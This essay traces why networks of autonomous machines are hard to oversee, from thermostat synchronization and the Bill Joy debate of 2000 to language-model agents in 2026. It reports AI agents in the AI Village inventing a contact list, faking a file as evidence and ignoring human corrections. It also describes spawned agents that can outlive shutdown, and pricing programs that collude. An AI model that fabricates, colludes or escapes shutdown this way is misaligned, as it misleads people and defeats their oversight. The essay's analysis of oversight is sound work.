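# Why networks of autonomous machines are harder to oversee than single machines, from the debate of 2000 to the AI agents of 2026

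## What overseeing a machine involves, and what changes when machines are linked

An autonomous machine is a device or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Thermostats and share-trading programs are both examples. Oversight is people's ability to observe and predict what such a machine does, to intervene, and to assign responsibility for its actions. Engineers have long experience overseeing single machines, but a network of autonomous machines is harder to oversee. A network is several machines whose actions or messages affect one another, whether or not one owner runs them all.

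The question came up around 2000 because cheap processors and the internet had made it realistic to plan for more connected devices than people could attend to individually. The industry used the term machine-to-machine, or M2M, for devices that exchange data with little or no human involvement. The question has returned because developers now give language models tools and let the resulting programs exchange messages and hand each other work. This is why Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that building well-behaved AI one model at a time is not enough.

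A system doesn't have to be fully autonomous to count as "autonomous" in this sense. In 2005 the US standards institute NIST reserved "fully autonomous" for a system "expected to accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention" (quoted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, 2025). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most AI agents fall short of full autonomy. Designers can also choose how autonomous an agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A machine becomes autonomous near the observer end of that scale, where the user stops approving every step. The user is then "above the loop", the computer scientist David Tennenhouse's phrase for people who set policy and supervise instead of taking part in each decision.

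An agent is an autonomous program that pursues a task. A language-model agent runs on a large language model and can use tools such as email or a command line.

### One machine

Suppose an air conditioner's thermostat is set to 20 °C with a dead band of 1.5 °C, so that it starts cooling at 20.75 °C and stops at 19.25 °C. People in the room can observe it because the display shows the temperature and they can hear the compressor. They can easily predict what it will do. If the unit is off and the room is at 20.5 °C and warming, it will start soon. They can intervene by turning the dial or pulling the plug. Responsibility is usually clear too. Whoever set the dial is responsible if the room is too cold, and the manufacturer is responsible if the sensor is broken.

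These four abilities depend on one another. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer reduces risk only with causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer lacks causal power if the stop button is broken or the workplace ignores their decisions by default. The paper also holds that power, knowledge and self-control together suffice for moral responsibility, so a person who cannot see into a machine, or cannot stop it, is a poor candidate for blame. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight in terms of monitoring and intervening by people whom an organisation has expressly assigned and trained. They warn against arrangements that give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Prediction deserves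 separate treatment, which neither paper gives it, because people can watch a system closely and still fail to predict what it will do.

Most of these abilities are harder to exercise over a language-model agent, even one that works alone. The agent runs in a loop: the model plans a step, acts through a tool, takes in the result and repeats. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for example, could send email, run commands and manage files. Observing such an agent means reading its written reasoning, its choice of tools and everything it produces, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that this material often arrives faster than anyone can review it. The agent's actions are hard to predict because developers build agents to be flexible, so no test beforehand can cover every possible sequence of actions. Users usually intervene through prompts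 that ask for their approval, but those who see many such prompts stop paying attention to them ("approval fatigue"). Nor can users rely on the agent to ask for help, since those in *Agents of Chaos* could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence.

Overseeing even one machine involves a long-standing difficulty, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge named the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least ready when it matters most. The comparison between one machine and many therefore starts from a single machine that people already control imperfectly.

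### What linking adds

When 10,000 of those air conditioners operate independently on one power grid, the number running at any moment is easier to predict than whether a particular unit is on. If each unit runs half the time, that number averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, or one per cent of the average. *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013) describes this steady state, in which total consumption stays constant apart from small fluctuations.

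To save electricity, the power company then broadcasts a command to raise every set point by one degree, so the new band runs from 20.25 to 21.75 °C. Every running unit in a room below 20.25 °C immediately switches off, and the idle ones stay idle until their rooms reach 21.75 °C. Demand drops, the rooms warm up roughly together, and the units switch back on at about the same time. Total power then swings up and down, although each thermostat works as designed.

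A common command was enough to synchronize these units, even though they never exchanged a message. In *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013) designed an algorithm that damps the swings without central management or communication between units. They proved that it works for identical units and used simulations for mixed ones.

Once machines affect one another, observing them is the first part of oversight to get harder, because they send messages that nobody reads. A printer that orders its own ink sends such messages, and the household learns of a mistaken order only when the wrong cartridge arrives. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file both can edit, as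 a link. The reasoning behind a decision may then be spread across several agents' records, with no single log containing all of it.

Totals can mislead when the machines are language-model agents, though they worked well for the thermostats. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents moved towards their partners' choices much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment found in pairs of people. Asking the agents did not help, because the responsibility they assigned had little relation to how they had compromised.

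A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns a machine's output to it as input, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces a howl. Such loops make behaviour harder to predict, because a small error can grow on each pass or circulate indefinitely. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a paper on the builders of multi-agent systems, describes "unproductive loops" in which agents keep interacting without making progress.

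The time people have to step in depends on coupling, which is how strongly and quickly a change in one machine affects another. Cars driving nose to tail are tightly coupled because when one driver brakes, the next must brake at once. The sociologist Charles Perrow first worked out his theory of "normal accidents" after the failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He held that when a system is both tightly coupled and complex, a major accident becomes more probable over time whatever safety measures people add. AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety site, explains complexity as a condition in which no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. *Beyond Normal Accidents* calls Perrow's theory needlessly pessimistic and proposes a systems approach to safety instead. The thermostat example supports this criticism, at least for simple machines, because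 a design change solved the problem.

A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failing part overloads, misinforms or triggers the next. If a heater trips one household circuit and the family plugs it into another that already carries the kettle, it can trip that one too. Reid and colleagues describe a cascade of misinformation in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment that gives agents from several companies their own computers, lasting memory and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the list.

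People could see all of this and repeatedly told the agents that there was no list. The messages did not correct the error, because the agents kept picking it up again from the file and their stored memories, and a person finally had to step in and end the search. This is one anecdote from an experiment with loose rules, but it shows that overseers can see what agents are doing and still be unable to intervene effectively.

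The standard defence against a cascade is a circuit breaker, a rule that halts activity across a system when some measure passes a set limit. But halting a network takes more than halting its lead agent. Reid and colleagues warn that when someone shuts down an agent that has started others, those others may keep running unseen unless the designer has made the shutdown extend to them.

Linked machines can also show emergent behaviour, which arises from their interaction and can't be found by examining any one part. Walkers who each follow the flattened grass, for example, make a path across a lawn that none of them planned. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, stresses that such patterns among AI agents are hard to detect or explain because nobody explicitly programs them. One unwelcome form is collusion, in which agents coordinate in ways that benefit them at the expense of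 others or of their overseers, as when two petrol stations on one road keep prices high through an unspoken understanding.

Responsibility is especially hard to assign when harm is emergent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases: the record has gaps, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find, or there was no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better logs help in the first two cases. In the third, tracing causes can at most identify the whole group, so people must settle in advance who will answer for the harm.

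### Counting pairs and states

Some of the difficulty comes from the number of possible pairs and joint states. Each of n machines could interact with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. If each machine has k states, the network has k^n joint states, because any state of one machine can occur alongside any combination of the others' states. The table uses k = 2, for machines that are either on or off, and compares each count with a smaller number that a simple arrangement gives.

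| Machines | Possible pairs | Links if the rest report to one hub machine | Joint states (k = 2) | Possible totals of machines running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 101 |
| 1,200 | 719,400 | 1,199 | about 1.7 × 10^361 | 1,201 |

A computer that checked a billion joint states a second would need about 40 trillion years to check all those of the hundred machines. Computer scientists call this problem state-space explosion. It makes model checking harder, because that method automatically searches a design's states for one that breaks a rule. *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017) notes that the states can require more memory than a computer has.

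Both formulas give upper limits. Most pairs may never interact, since a hundred machines need only 99 links if one of them serves as a hub. Many joint states can never occur, and many others differ in ways that do not matter to the overseer. A power company needs to know how many identical air conditioners are running, not which ones, so for a hundred units it has to distinguish only 101 possibilities, the counts from 0 to 100.

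Good design can reduce the work of checking further. *Finite-state concurrent programs can be expressed pairwise* (2008) shows that designers can describe any set of interacting finite-state programs pair by pair. For programs described this way, the time needed to check that nothing forbidden happens grows roughly with the square of the number of programs times the square of the number of states in each. For a hundred two-state programs, that product is 40,000.

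Language-model agents do not fit this method well, because nobody can write out all the states of a program that takes in free text. Their designers can still narrow what passes between them, for instance by replacing free text with a form that has fixed fields. Many real systems are also far from the upper limit. Reid and colleagues, who talked with companies in mid-2026, report that firms rarely set out to build systems of connected agents, and that where one agent routes a query to another, often only one is active at a time.

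### Who owns the machines

The number of machines matters less to an overseer than who controls them, and discussions of "multi-agent systems" often run together three arrangements.

An owner may run many copies of one machine. This arrangement is the easiest to govern because there is one design to study and one authority that can stop every copy. But a flaw in the design is present in every copy, so they can fail together.

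An owner may instead run different machines side by side, as in the AI Village, where the agents came from different companies. Authority is still undivided, but the machines can misread each other. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes an accurate but incomplete sentence to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Using different models also protects against shared errors less than one would hope. Kim and colleagues, whose results Reid and colleagues cite, tested more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

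When the machines belong to many owners, nobody can read all the logs or stop all the machines. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It points out that agents that serve their users faithfully can still come into conflict if those users' interests diverge. A contract or a platform's rules may bind the owners, but on the open internet there may be no common rules.

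A firm can enter this last arrangement without noticing. Suppose it puts a service agent on its website for human customers, and a customer sends her own agent to the site. The firm is then dealing with a machine whose logs it cannot read and which it cannot switch off.

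## Bill Joy's warning of 2000 and the replies to it

In April 2000 the magazine Wired published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices at the scale of molecules) might lead to human extinction, and he asked scientists to give up some of the research. The warning drew attention because Joy was an insider who had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped create the programming language Java. A press item, *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, lists seven broadcasters and programmes he appeared on between 13 and 17 March.

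Joy also worked on linking machines. Sun's Jini software, which he championed, let devices find and use one another without anyone setting them up. He told Computerworld that a new device registers with a lookup service, which records what the device can do. A laptop that needs to print can then find a printer through the lookup service. Jini devices could also send each other programs to run, as well as data. Joy told Discover that networked devices could be much simpler than PCs, "and just in time, before we all go crazy". An earlier Wired article, Kelly and Reiss's *One Huge Computer*, described Jini as a way to realise an old dream of digital culture, a planetary system of interacting machines. Joy was well placed to ask what might go wrong in such a system, but he devoted very little of his essay to that question.

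### Three arguments in one essay

Joy runs together arguments about copying, dependence and cascades, and they need separate answers.

Most of the essay is about machines and organisms that copy themselves. Joy writes that a bomb explodes only once, but one robot can become many. If a machine copied itself once a day, and so did every copy, there would be more than a billion of them after 30 days. He adds that nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas a small group might need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies. An accident or a malicious act could therefore start something that nobody could stop. His examples are an engineered plague and "gray goo", the name for tiny self-copying devices that spread until they have destroyed all other life. He thought that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. He also thought that molecular "assemblers",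 the machines behind the gray goo scenario, were likely within 20 years, but that time has passed without a working one.

Joy knew from 25 years of work on networks that messages can multiply out of control too. He considered this a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. He was far more afraid of copying in the physical world. But the harm from a network failure depends on what the network is used for. People lose some messages when an email network fails, but they may lose electricity if the network controls a power grid.

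Joy found the argument about dependence in a draft of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who quoted a passage and named its author only on the next page. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but felt he had to answer his argument.

Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people. People then let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better, while society grows too complex for people to make the decisions that keep it running. Eventually people can't turn the machines off, since doing so "would amount to suicide". This happens without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. If people do stay in control, he expects "large systems of machines" to be in the hands of a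 tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's work.

The passage describes people losing the ability to intervene even though the off switch still works. Its weak point is the inference that people can't supervise machines whose decisions they couldn't make themselves. A power company can tell whether the lights are on, and replace a control program that keeps failing, even if no employee could do the program's calculations by hand. But this kind of supervision requires an alternative to switch to, and a society that had let its alternatives decay would be in the position Kaczynski describes.

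Joy spends only two sentences on cascades. He says technology produces surprises because it enters systems with many interacting parts and feedback between them, and any change will "cascade in ways that are difficult to predict". His examples come from biology. Overusing antibiotics makes them less effective because they kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply, and mosquitoes became resistant to DDT in a similar way. Joy had learned about complex systems in the 1990s from scientists such as the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, but he did not apply the point to computer networks. It applies well to them because machines can cause a cascade without being intelligent or copying themselves, as the thermostats did when they swung a grid's demand up and down.

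Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected a nanotechnological immune system for the planet because it might attack the life it was supposed to protect. His models were the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, backed by inspection and an ethical oath for scientists. If relinquishment worked at all, it would work against copying, because preventing the first machine would prevent all its copies. It would do little against cascades, because a network's parts can all be ordinary products that come from research no one would have to give up.

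The technology industry was not persuaded. Chaudhry (2000) reported in *Valley to Bill Joy* that the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle called relinquishment foolish because other countries might go ahead. The roboticist Hans Moravec said that people would turn into robots and that this was desirable. Joy told Chaudhry that ordinary people seemed "more able to get the point".

### Society as a brake

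The most detailed reply came from John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision, saying that he had looked at technology by itself and so could not see the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that shape it. Forecasters in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear plant in every home, but environmentalists, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable until consumers and protesters turned against them.

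Brown and Duguid's longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), adds figures on nuclear power. As late as 1974, experts predicted about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country had about 100. Brown and Duguid compare such forecasts to counting "1, 2, 3, … one million". The criticism is fair to Joy on nanotechnology, where he went from the news that molecular-scale electronics had become practical to the prospect of assemblers within 20 years. Brown and Duguid also admit that a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts, so Joy might be both useful and wrong.

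The nuclear comparison is less helpful for networks, because social controls depend on somebody noticing that there is something to control. Neighbours can see a power station, and an inspector can visit it. When a supplier's computer starts placing orders with a customer's computer, there is nothing to see and nobody has to apply for a permit.

Brown and Duguid made a good case that networks can help overseers. The internet lets a computer virus spread quickly, but it also spreads the remedy and helps investigators trace the source. Laboratories that work together monitor one another. And users under attack can always disconnect. This last claim conflicts with the passage from Kaczynski, in which disconnecting would do too much harm, and Brown and Duguid don't answer that part of the passage.

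They also wrote about "bots", programs that search and negotiate for people over the internet. They thought bots might cause "collisions", and that somebody would have to decide who was responsible. The law treats a person who acts independently differently from an agent who acts for someone else, and an autonomous program doesn't fit clearly into either category. They expected no serious collisions soon. In an endnote they conceded that rich countries had become remarkably dependent on fragile computer networks, but set the matter aside because "threats to computer networks are not threats to the existence of humanity".

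Joy had dismissed runaway copying on networks for much the same reason, since an outage hardly counts when the standard is extinction. Both sides therefore left out the possibility that linked machines might do serious damage, well short of extinction, while nobody could follow what they were doing.

### Could machines engineer a cartel?

Brown and Duguid argued that robots' greatest handicap is their lack of a social life. They wrote that artificial life would remain mainly a metaphor for society, and not a threat to it, at least until it could manage one of a list of social activities. The 2000 version lists eight. In 2001 they added designing a lab and reaching an agreement, and changed "sing in a choir" to "form a choir". They also required machines to do these things "among themselves", which made the list a test for groups of machines that a single clever robot could not pass.

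They were partly joking, but the list can be checked once each item has a criterion. The table lists suggested criteria and separates what machines could do by exchanging messages from what they could do only if people gave them legal or political standing.

| Item on the 2001 list | What would count as a pass | Do people have to grant standing? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a debate | Agents answer one another's arguments | No |
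| Form a choir | Agents fit separate parts into one performance | No |
| Take a class | Agents improve after other agents teach them | No |
| Survive a committee meeting | Agents discuss a matter, decide it and act on the decision | No |
| Join a union | A union accepts agents as members | Yes |
| Design a lab | Agents produce a plan that someone can build | No |
| Pass a law | A legislature counts agents' votes | Yes |
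| Engineer a cartel | Agents for rival sellers keep prices above the competitive level | No |
| Reach an agreement | Agents with different aims settle on terms | No |
| Summon a constitutional convention | Delegates answer the agents' call | Yes |

Brown and Duguid join the items with "or", so read literally, the list requires machines to meet only one. Language-model agents can reasonably be said to "reach an agreement", since those in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* moved towards their partners' choices. The committee meeting is more doubtful, because the AI Village agents searched for a contact list that did not exist. As for the cartel, pricing programs in economists' simulations have kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Machines still cannot meet the three items that need standing, because people have not granted it to them.

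So machines have met the test as literally worded, and sooner than its authors seem to have expected. In 2000 they thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and learning abilities of a five-year-old. Today's language models have made that judgement out of date, at least for language. But the list is a poor measure of danger, because a choir is harmless and the thermostats disturbed a power grid without any social skills. The cartel is the only item that is harmful in itself. It is also the one for which a group matters most, since a single seller can't form a cartel.

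### Oversight without giving up the research

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, and often defended him against people who thought the technology impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that patients would lose treatments, and that there was no single nanotechnology programme to cancel because the field was the result of miniaturization in countless projects. He also argued that a ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it without rules.

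He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would give up only the most dangerous designs, such as devices able to copy themselves in the natural environment. He wanted to combine this with regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance. He also endorsed Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a device doesn't carry the instructions for copying itself and has to get them from a secure central server, so copying stops if the server doesn't send them.

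In this design, linking machines makes them easier to control. A device that depends on the server can't keep copying itself after its owners lose track of it, as a device that holds its own instructions can. But an intruder who took over the server would control every device, and a mistaken instruction would reach all of them, much as one command from the power company synchronized thousands of air conditioners. The design also doesn't stop anyone from building machines without it.

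Kurzweil cited computer viruses, self-copying programs that had not existed a few decades earlier, as evidence that defences can keep pace. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they infected, but he put the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers and the links between them. He doesn't show how he arrived at the figure. Even if it is right, it is an average over past attacks, so we can't infer much from it about the worst attack still to come.

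Joy attributed the same history to luck, telling Reiss (2003) in the interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* that it was fortunate nobody had sent round a virus that erased people's disks. He blamed Microsoft for connecting systems designed for isolated desktop computers to the internet without considering attackers. He described Jini as a partial attempt to make networked systems reliable and secure. He stood by his essay, but sounded more worried about network failures than he had in 2000.

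Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, doubted that anyone could reason out such futures in advance. *Not By Reason Alone*, his reply in MIT Technology Review (2000), gives examples from computing. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and the American defence department backed the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying more machines. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which had not been the aim, and nobody foresaw the web. Dertouzos noted that people can't agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so he saw no basis for deciding beforehand which knowledge to forgo. He wanted researchers to carry on, stay vigilant and stop when danger was imminent.

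Dertouzos's examples count against Joy's confidence about robots, but equally against confidence that a line of research is safe. Two of them involved people linking computers and failing to predict the result. "Stop when danger is imminent" is good advice when the danger appears early and stopping is still possible. Tightly coupled machines may leave very little time between the first sign of trouble and the damage, and stopping machines that everyone depends on may do more harm than letting them run. His advice therefore assumes that people can observe the machines and intervene, and networks put both abilities at risk.

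### What "machine-to-machine" meant in the trade press

While this debate went on, companies were selling networks of machines with hardly any reference to it. Their sales pitch for M2M was efficiency.

*M2M*, a strategy+business article from the early years of third-generation mobile phones, takes its examples from English pubs and plastics factories. Pub gaming machines could report their takings every night and receive new games by wireless, so the owner no longer had to move them from pub to pub. Factories kept plastic resin in silos that needed refilling every 5 to 30 days, and most sent a technician to bang on the side with a wrench to find out how much was left. A wireless sensor could report the level or alert the supplier's computers. The article gives the main obstacle as "change management", meaning staff unfamiliar with wireless technology.

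Despite its alarming headline, Urgent Communications' 2004 story *Big brother is coming to your town* describes machine-to-machine (M2M) devices favourably. A waste company fitted its lorries with tracking modules, which stopped drivers from skipping collections or demanding bribes. A Pennsylvania electricity company had 6,200 automatic meters reporting wirelessly. One consultancy expected manufacturers to produce almost 880 million new M2M devices a year by 2010. Nothing in the story suggests that the devices might affect each other in unwanted ways.

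The automation writer Jim Pinto came closer to the problem. Pinto (2004), in *The M2M (Machine-to-Machine) Revolution*, predicted that more machines than people would soon be on the internet, and that devices would sense, control and optimize themselves without human intervention. He wrote that M2M comes in countless forms, "mostly designed not to be directly perceivable by people". That should worry anyone responsible for oversight, but Pinto saw a benefit, because the hidden traffic would give managers a clearer view of their equipment. He also quoted a consultant who looked forward to M2M turning the chain from maker to customer into a "feedback loop". Pinto asked how businesses and society would deal with all these machines and called this perhaps the most important issue, but he then discussed revenue.

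Both views of visibility can be right. A silo's owner learns more about it from a sensor than from a wrench. But the sensor measures only the silo, and nobody has a comparable instrument for the orders and replies between the factory's computers and the supplier's. If the supplier's program misreads a level and sends an unneeded tanker, both firms can have excellent data about their own equipment and still not know why the tanker came.

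People did worry about conversation between machines, though little of it reached print. A blog post, *The Early Notion of Machine-to-Machine Communication* (2010), quotes a 1985 book by G. Simons, subtitled *The Menace of the Computer*. Simons imagined two computers that exchange more words than all human beings have ever spoken in the time a person takes to ask what they are talking about. The quantity is wildly exaggerated, but the point about speed is sound, since a person can't supervise a conversation by asking about it afterwards. The blogger took the passage as inspiration and used it in a 1995 paper on production planning.

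By about 2007, *Hop, jump, and spread* in Electronics News was calling M2M a marketing buzzword. It quotes Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, who looked forward to "machines talking to machines, leaving humans to provide the inspiration and intuition". The article raises problems with batteries, security and radio interference. Interference is a small example of machines affecting one another, since each extra transmitter on a shared band cuts the speed or range of the others. One editor's wireless loudspeakers and network could each work well alone, but when he used them together, the speakers either halved the network's speed or stopped it.

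### Robots in the headlines, a swarm in a novel

The general press had even less to say about networks. Reuters summarized Joy's essay as a nightmare of "supersmart machines" that drive humanity to extinction. Dixon's *Our Technological Future* (2000), a long feature in a local newspaper, covered robots, genetics and nanotechnology and asked whether the future would resemble *Star Trek* or *Terminator*, but it didn't mention Joy's sentences on cascades. This was hardly the journalists' fault, since Joy himself had emphasized copying and intelligent robots.

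Popular fiction came closest with Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, published in late 2002. Reason's *Be Afraid* (2002) described it as effectively a fictional version of Joy's essay, but the danger in the novel comes from a group of machines. The physicist Freeman Dyson explains in The New York Review of Books that one company makes tiny robots that work together like an army of ants, and another writes the software that coordinates large numbers of autonomous agents and gives the robots their intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *When Robots Turn Deadly* adds that Crichton's engineers remove the design features that would have limited the robots, rush them into the desert for testing and keep building more after the trouble starts.

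Dyson objected to the physics of Crichton's novel. According to a summary by Phronesis, *Dyson On Grey Goo, Bioterrorism, and Censorship*, he calculated that robots the size of red blood cells could travel at no more than 2 millimetres a second. A swarm would need more than eight minutes to cross a metre at that speed, so people could walk away from it. Sunlight would also give each robot too little power to do what the plot requires. These objections rule out the physical swarm but don't apply to its software, because programs that coordinate with one another don't have to move through air. Reviewers, though, generally read the novel as a story about nanotechnology, and Time (2002) introduced it as Crichton's move "from dino to nano".

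The public therefore worried little about networks of machines, as distinct from robots. People did worry about computer viruses and about companies watching them, but those threats came from other people using the network. Hardly anyone outside the technical world wrote about well-meant machines that might disrupt one another. The trade articles were written for buyers and sellers of the equipment, so they can't show how many people privately had this thought. The computer engineers who planned such networks, including Tennenhouse and a committee of the US National Research Council, discussed this possibility more openly.

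## What computer engineers predicted in 2000 and 2001

In May 2000, a month after Joy's essay appeared, Tennenhouse (2000) asked in *Proactive Computing* what should happen once networked computers outnumber people by a hundred or a thousand to one. He had run the computing research office at DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, before becoming head of research at the chip maker Intel. He wanted researchers to treat office computing as a solved problem and turn to machines that sense and act on the physical world with little human help. He therefore had to explain why people could not stay involved in every decision.

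In 2001 the National Research Council published *Embedded, Everywhere*, in which a committee of engineers set out the research such networks would need. Tennenhouse had provided the "original impetus" for the study, and DARPA helped pay for it. Deborah Estrin of the University of California at Los Angeles chaired the committee, whose members included Nancy Leveson, an MIT specialist in software safety, and Jim Waldo of Joy's company, Sun Microsystems. The committee cited Joy's essay in a footnote. The committee expected much the same networks as Tennenhouse, but it drew on the study of accidents and was less confident than he was that people could supervise these networks.

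### Too fast and too many

Tennenhouse expected manufacturers to ship about 8.3 billion processors in 2000, more than one for every person alive. Only 150 million of them, under 2 per cent, would go into the laptops, desktops and servers that most computer scientists studied. Nearly all the rest would go into objects such as vehicles and buildings. These figures count chips, not networked machines. More than three quarters of the chips were simple controllers that handle four or eight bits at a time, and Tennenhouse acknowledged that the data such devices collect had so far stayed on them because they lacked network connections. He forecast that engineers would connect them, which could increase the number of nodes on the internet another 50-fold.

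Speed was one of Tennenhouse's two reasons for taking people out of the loop, the cycle in which a machine senses, decides, acts and senses the result. Antilock brakes already release and reapply pressure faster than a driver could pump the pedal, so a driver could not approve each pulse in time. Tennenhouse expected many more machines to work faster than people can. He thought the real difficulty was feedback, because such machines change what their sensors measure.

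His other reason was the number of machines. An operator who spends ten seconds on each machine can check a thousand in just under three hours, but a million would take about 116 days without a break. Hiring more operators would allow more machines to be checked, but each operator would still be just as slow. Slowing the machines down would help with speed, but would often make them less useful.

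### Above the loop

Tennenhouse proposed putting people "above the loop" as supervisors. With antilock brakes, an engineer decides in advance how much the wheels may slip, and the brakes then apply that limit automatically.

Tennenhouse thought the numbers would grow fastest for "knowbots", software agents that need no hardware of their own. He called millions of active agents per user "not unreasonable", and with a few billion users he expected "many trillions of agents" to deal with one another. Even with only a thousand agents each, three billion users would have three trillion. He complained that researchers mostly studied small groups of agents, and called for technologies that would keep agents under human control while letting them negotiate among themselves within the objectives and constraints of the whole system.

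Tennenhouse described two parts of such a technology. Control software could keep a system within broad safe limits and leave the details to statistical methods whose stability engineers can guarantee only roughly. In a greenhouse, for example, the software might open and close the vents in any pattern that kept the temperature between 10 and 30 °C. Simulations could also run ahead of the real system to predict its behavior. Both ideas are easier to apply to a greenhouse than to a million agents with different owners. Tennenhouse asked how people should supervise "thousands of computers and/or millions of knowbots", but left the question to future research.

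One of his other proposals would make supervision harder. A sensor that detected something interesting could send a small program into the network to give its neighbours new tasks, or even to reassign the servers that would normally direct it. The network might respond faster, but the supervisor would have to keep track of a chain of command that the machines could rearrange.

Tennenhouse also wanted networks to keep "chains of evidence", so that people could trace any piece of data back through every stage of processing to its original sensor. For example, a city's network might report that a bridge is carrying too much weight, using readings from forty strain gauges that several programs have filtered and averaged. If one gauge had come loose, an engineer could use the record to find it. But the record would show only what data the network used. If the network closed the bridge, the engineer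 would also need to know why, and Tennenhouse did not ask for a similar record of decisions or of negotiations between agents.

### Sound parts in an unsound whole

The National Research Council defined reliability as the likelihood that a system will satisfy its specification under given conditions and for a given time. Testing each part against its own specification does not show that the whole is reliable, partly because small failure rates add up. If a network needs all of its 1,000 parts, and each independently works 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole works about 37 per cent of the time. Engineers can deal with this by adding spare parts.

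Spares don't help when every part works but the combination is wrong. Suppose one controller in a meeting room opens a window when the air is stale, and another turns up the heating when the room is cold. In a full room in January, the window stays open and the heating runs at full power. Both controllers meet their specifications, so a technician who tests either one alone will find no fault. The National Research Council expected the dangers of embedded networks to emerge this way, once people combined the components, and wrote that these dangers would "not be immediately visible from any particular piece".

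Large numbers can also make a network sturdier than a single machine. If a farm has a sensor for every square metre and one fails, the system can estimate the missing reading from neighbouring sensors, and that patch still gets its water. But a network that compensates for failed parts also hides the failures. The National Research Council worried that users would go on trusting a system after it had used up its spares and was "on the edge of disaster". It therefore wanted networks to report how well they were performing as a whole, which a list of working parts cannot show.

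### When a part sends false data

A failed part is often easiest to deal with when it stops, because other parts or the user can notice and isolate it. It is much harder to handle when it keeps sending wrong information or instructions. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, and the National Research Council warned that it can contaminate parts that are working normally.

A cold store might have three temperature sensors and a controller set to keep their average at 4 °C. If one sensor stops reporting, the controller averages the other two and the food is safe. If that sensor sticks at 19 °C, the average rises to 9 °C and the controller cools the room until the two good sensors read −3.5 °C, because −3.5, −3.5 and 19 average 4. By then the food may have frozen, even though the chiller, the controller and the other two sensors all worked as designed.

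A controller that uses the middle reading instead of the average will ignore the stuck sensor. The problem is harder without a central controller, as in many of the networks the committee had in mind. Suppose each sensor runs its own chiller, and all three chillers should switch on together when the temperature passes 4 °C. Sensor A reads 3.9 and sensor B reads 4.1, which is a normal difference. Sensor C is faulty and sends 3.9 to A but 4.1 to B. The middle reading is then 3.9 at A, whose chiller stays off, and 4.1 at B, whose chiller switches on.

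Having A and B compare messages doesn't help. If B reports that C sent 4.1, nothing in A's data shows whether C sent two different figures or B is passing on the wrong one. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that four machines can be sure of agreeing when one of them may fail in this way, but three cannot unless they sign their messages in a way that a faulty machine can't forge.

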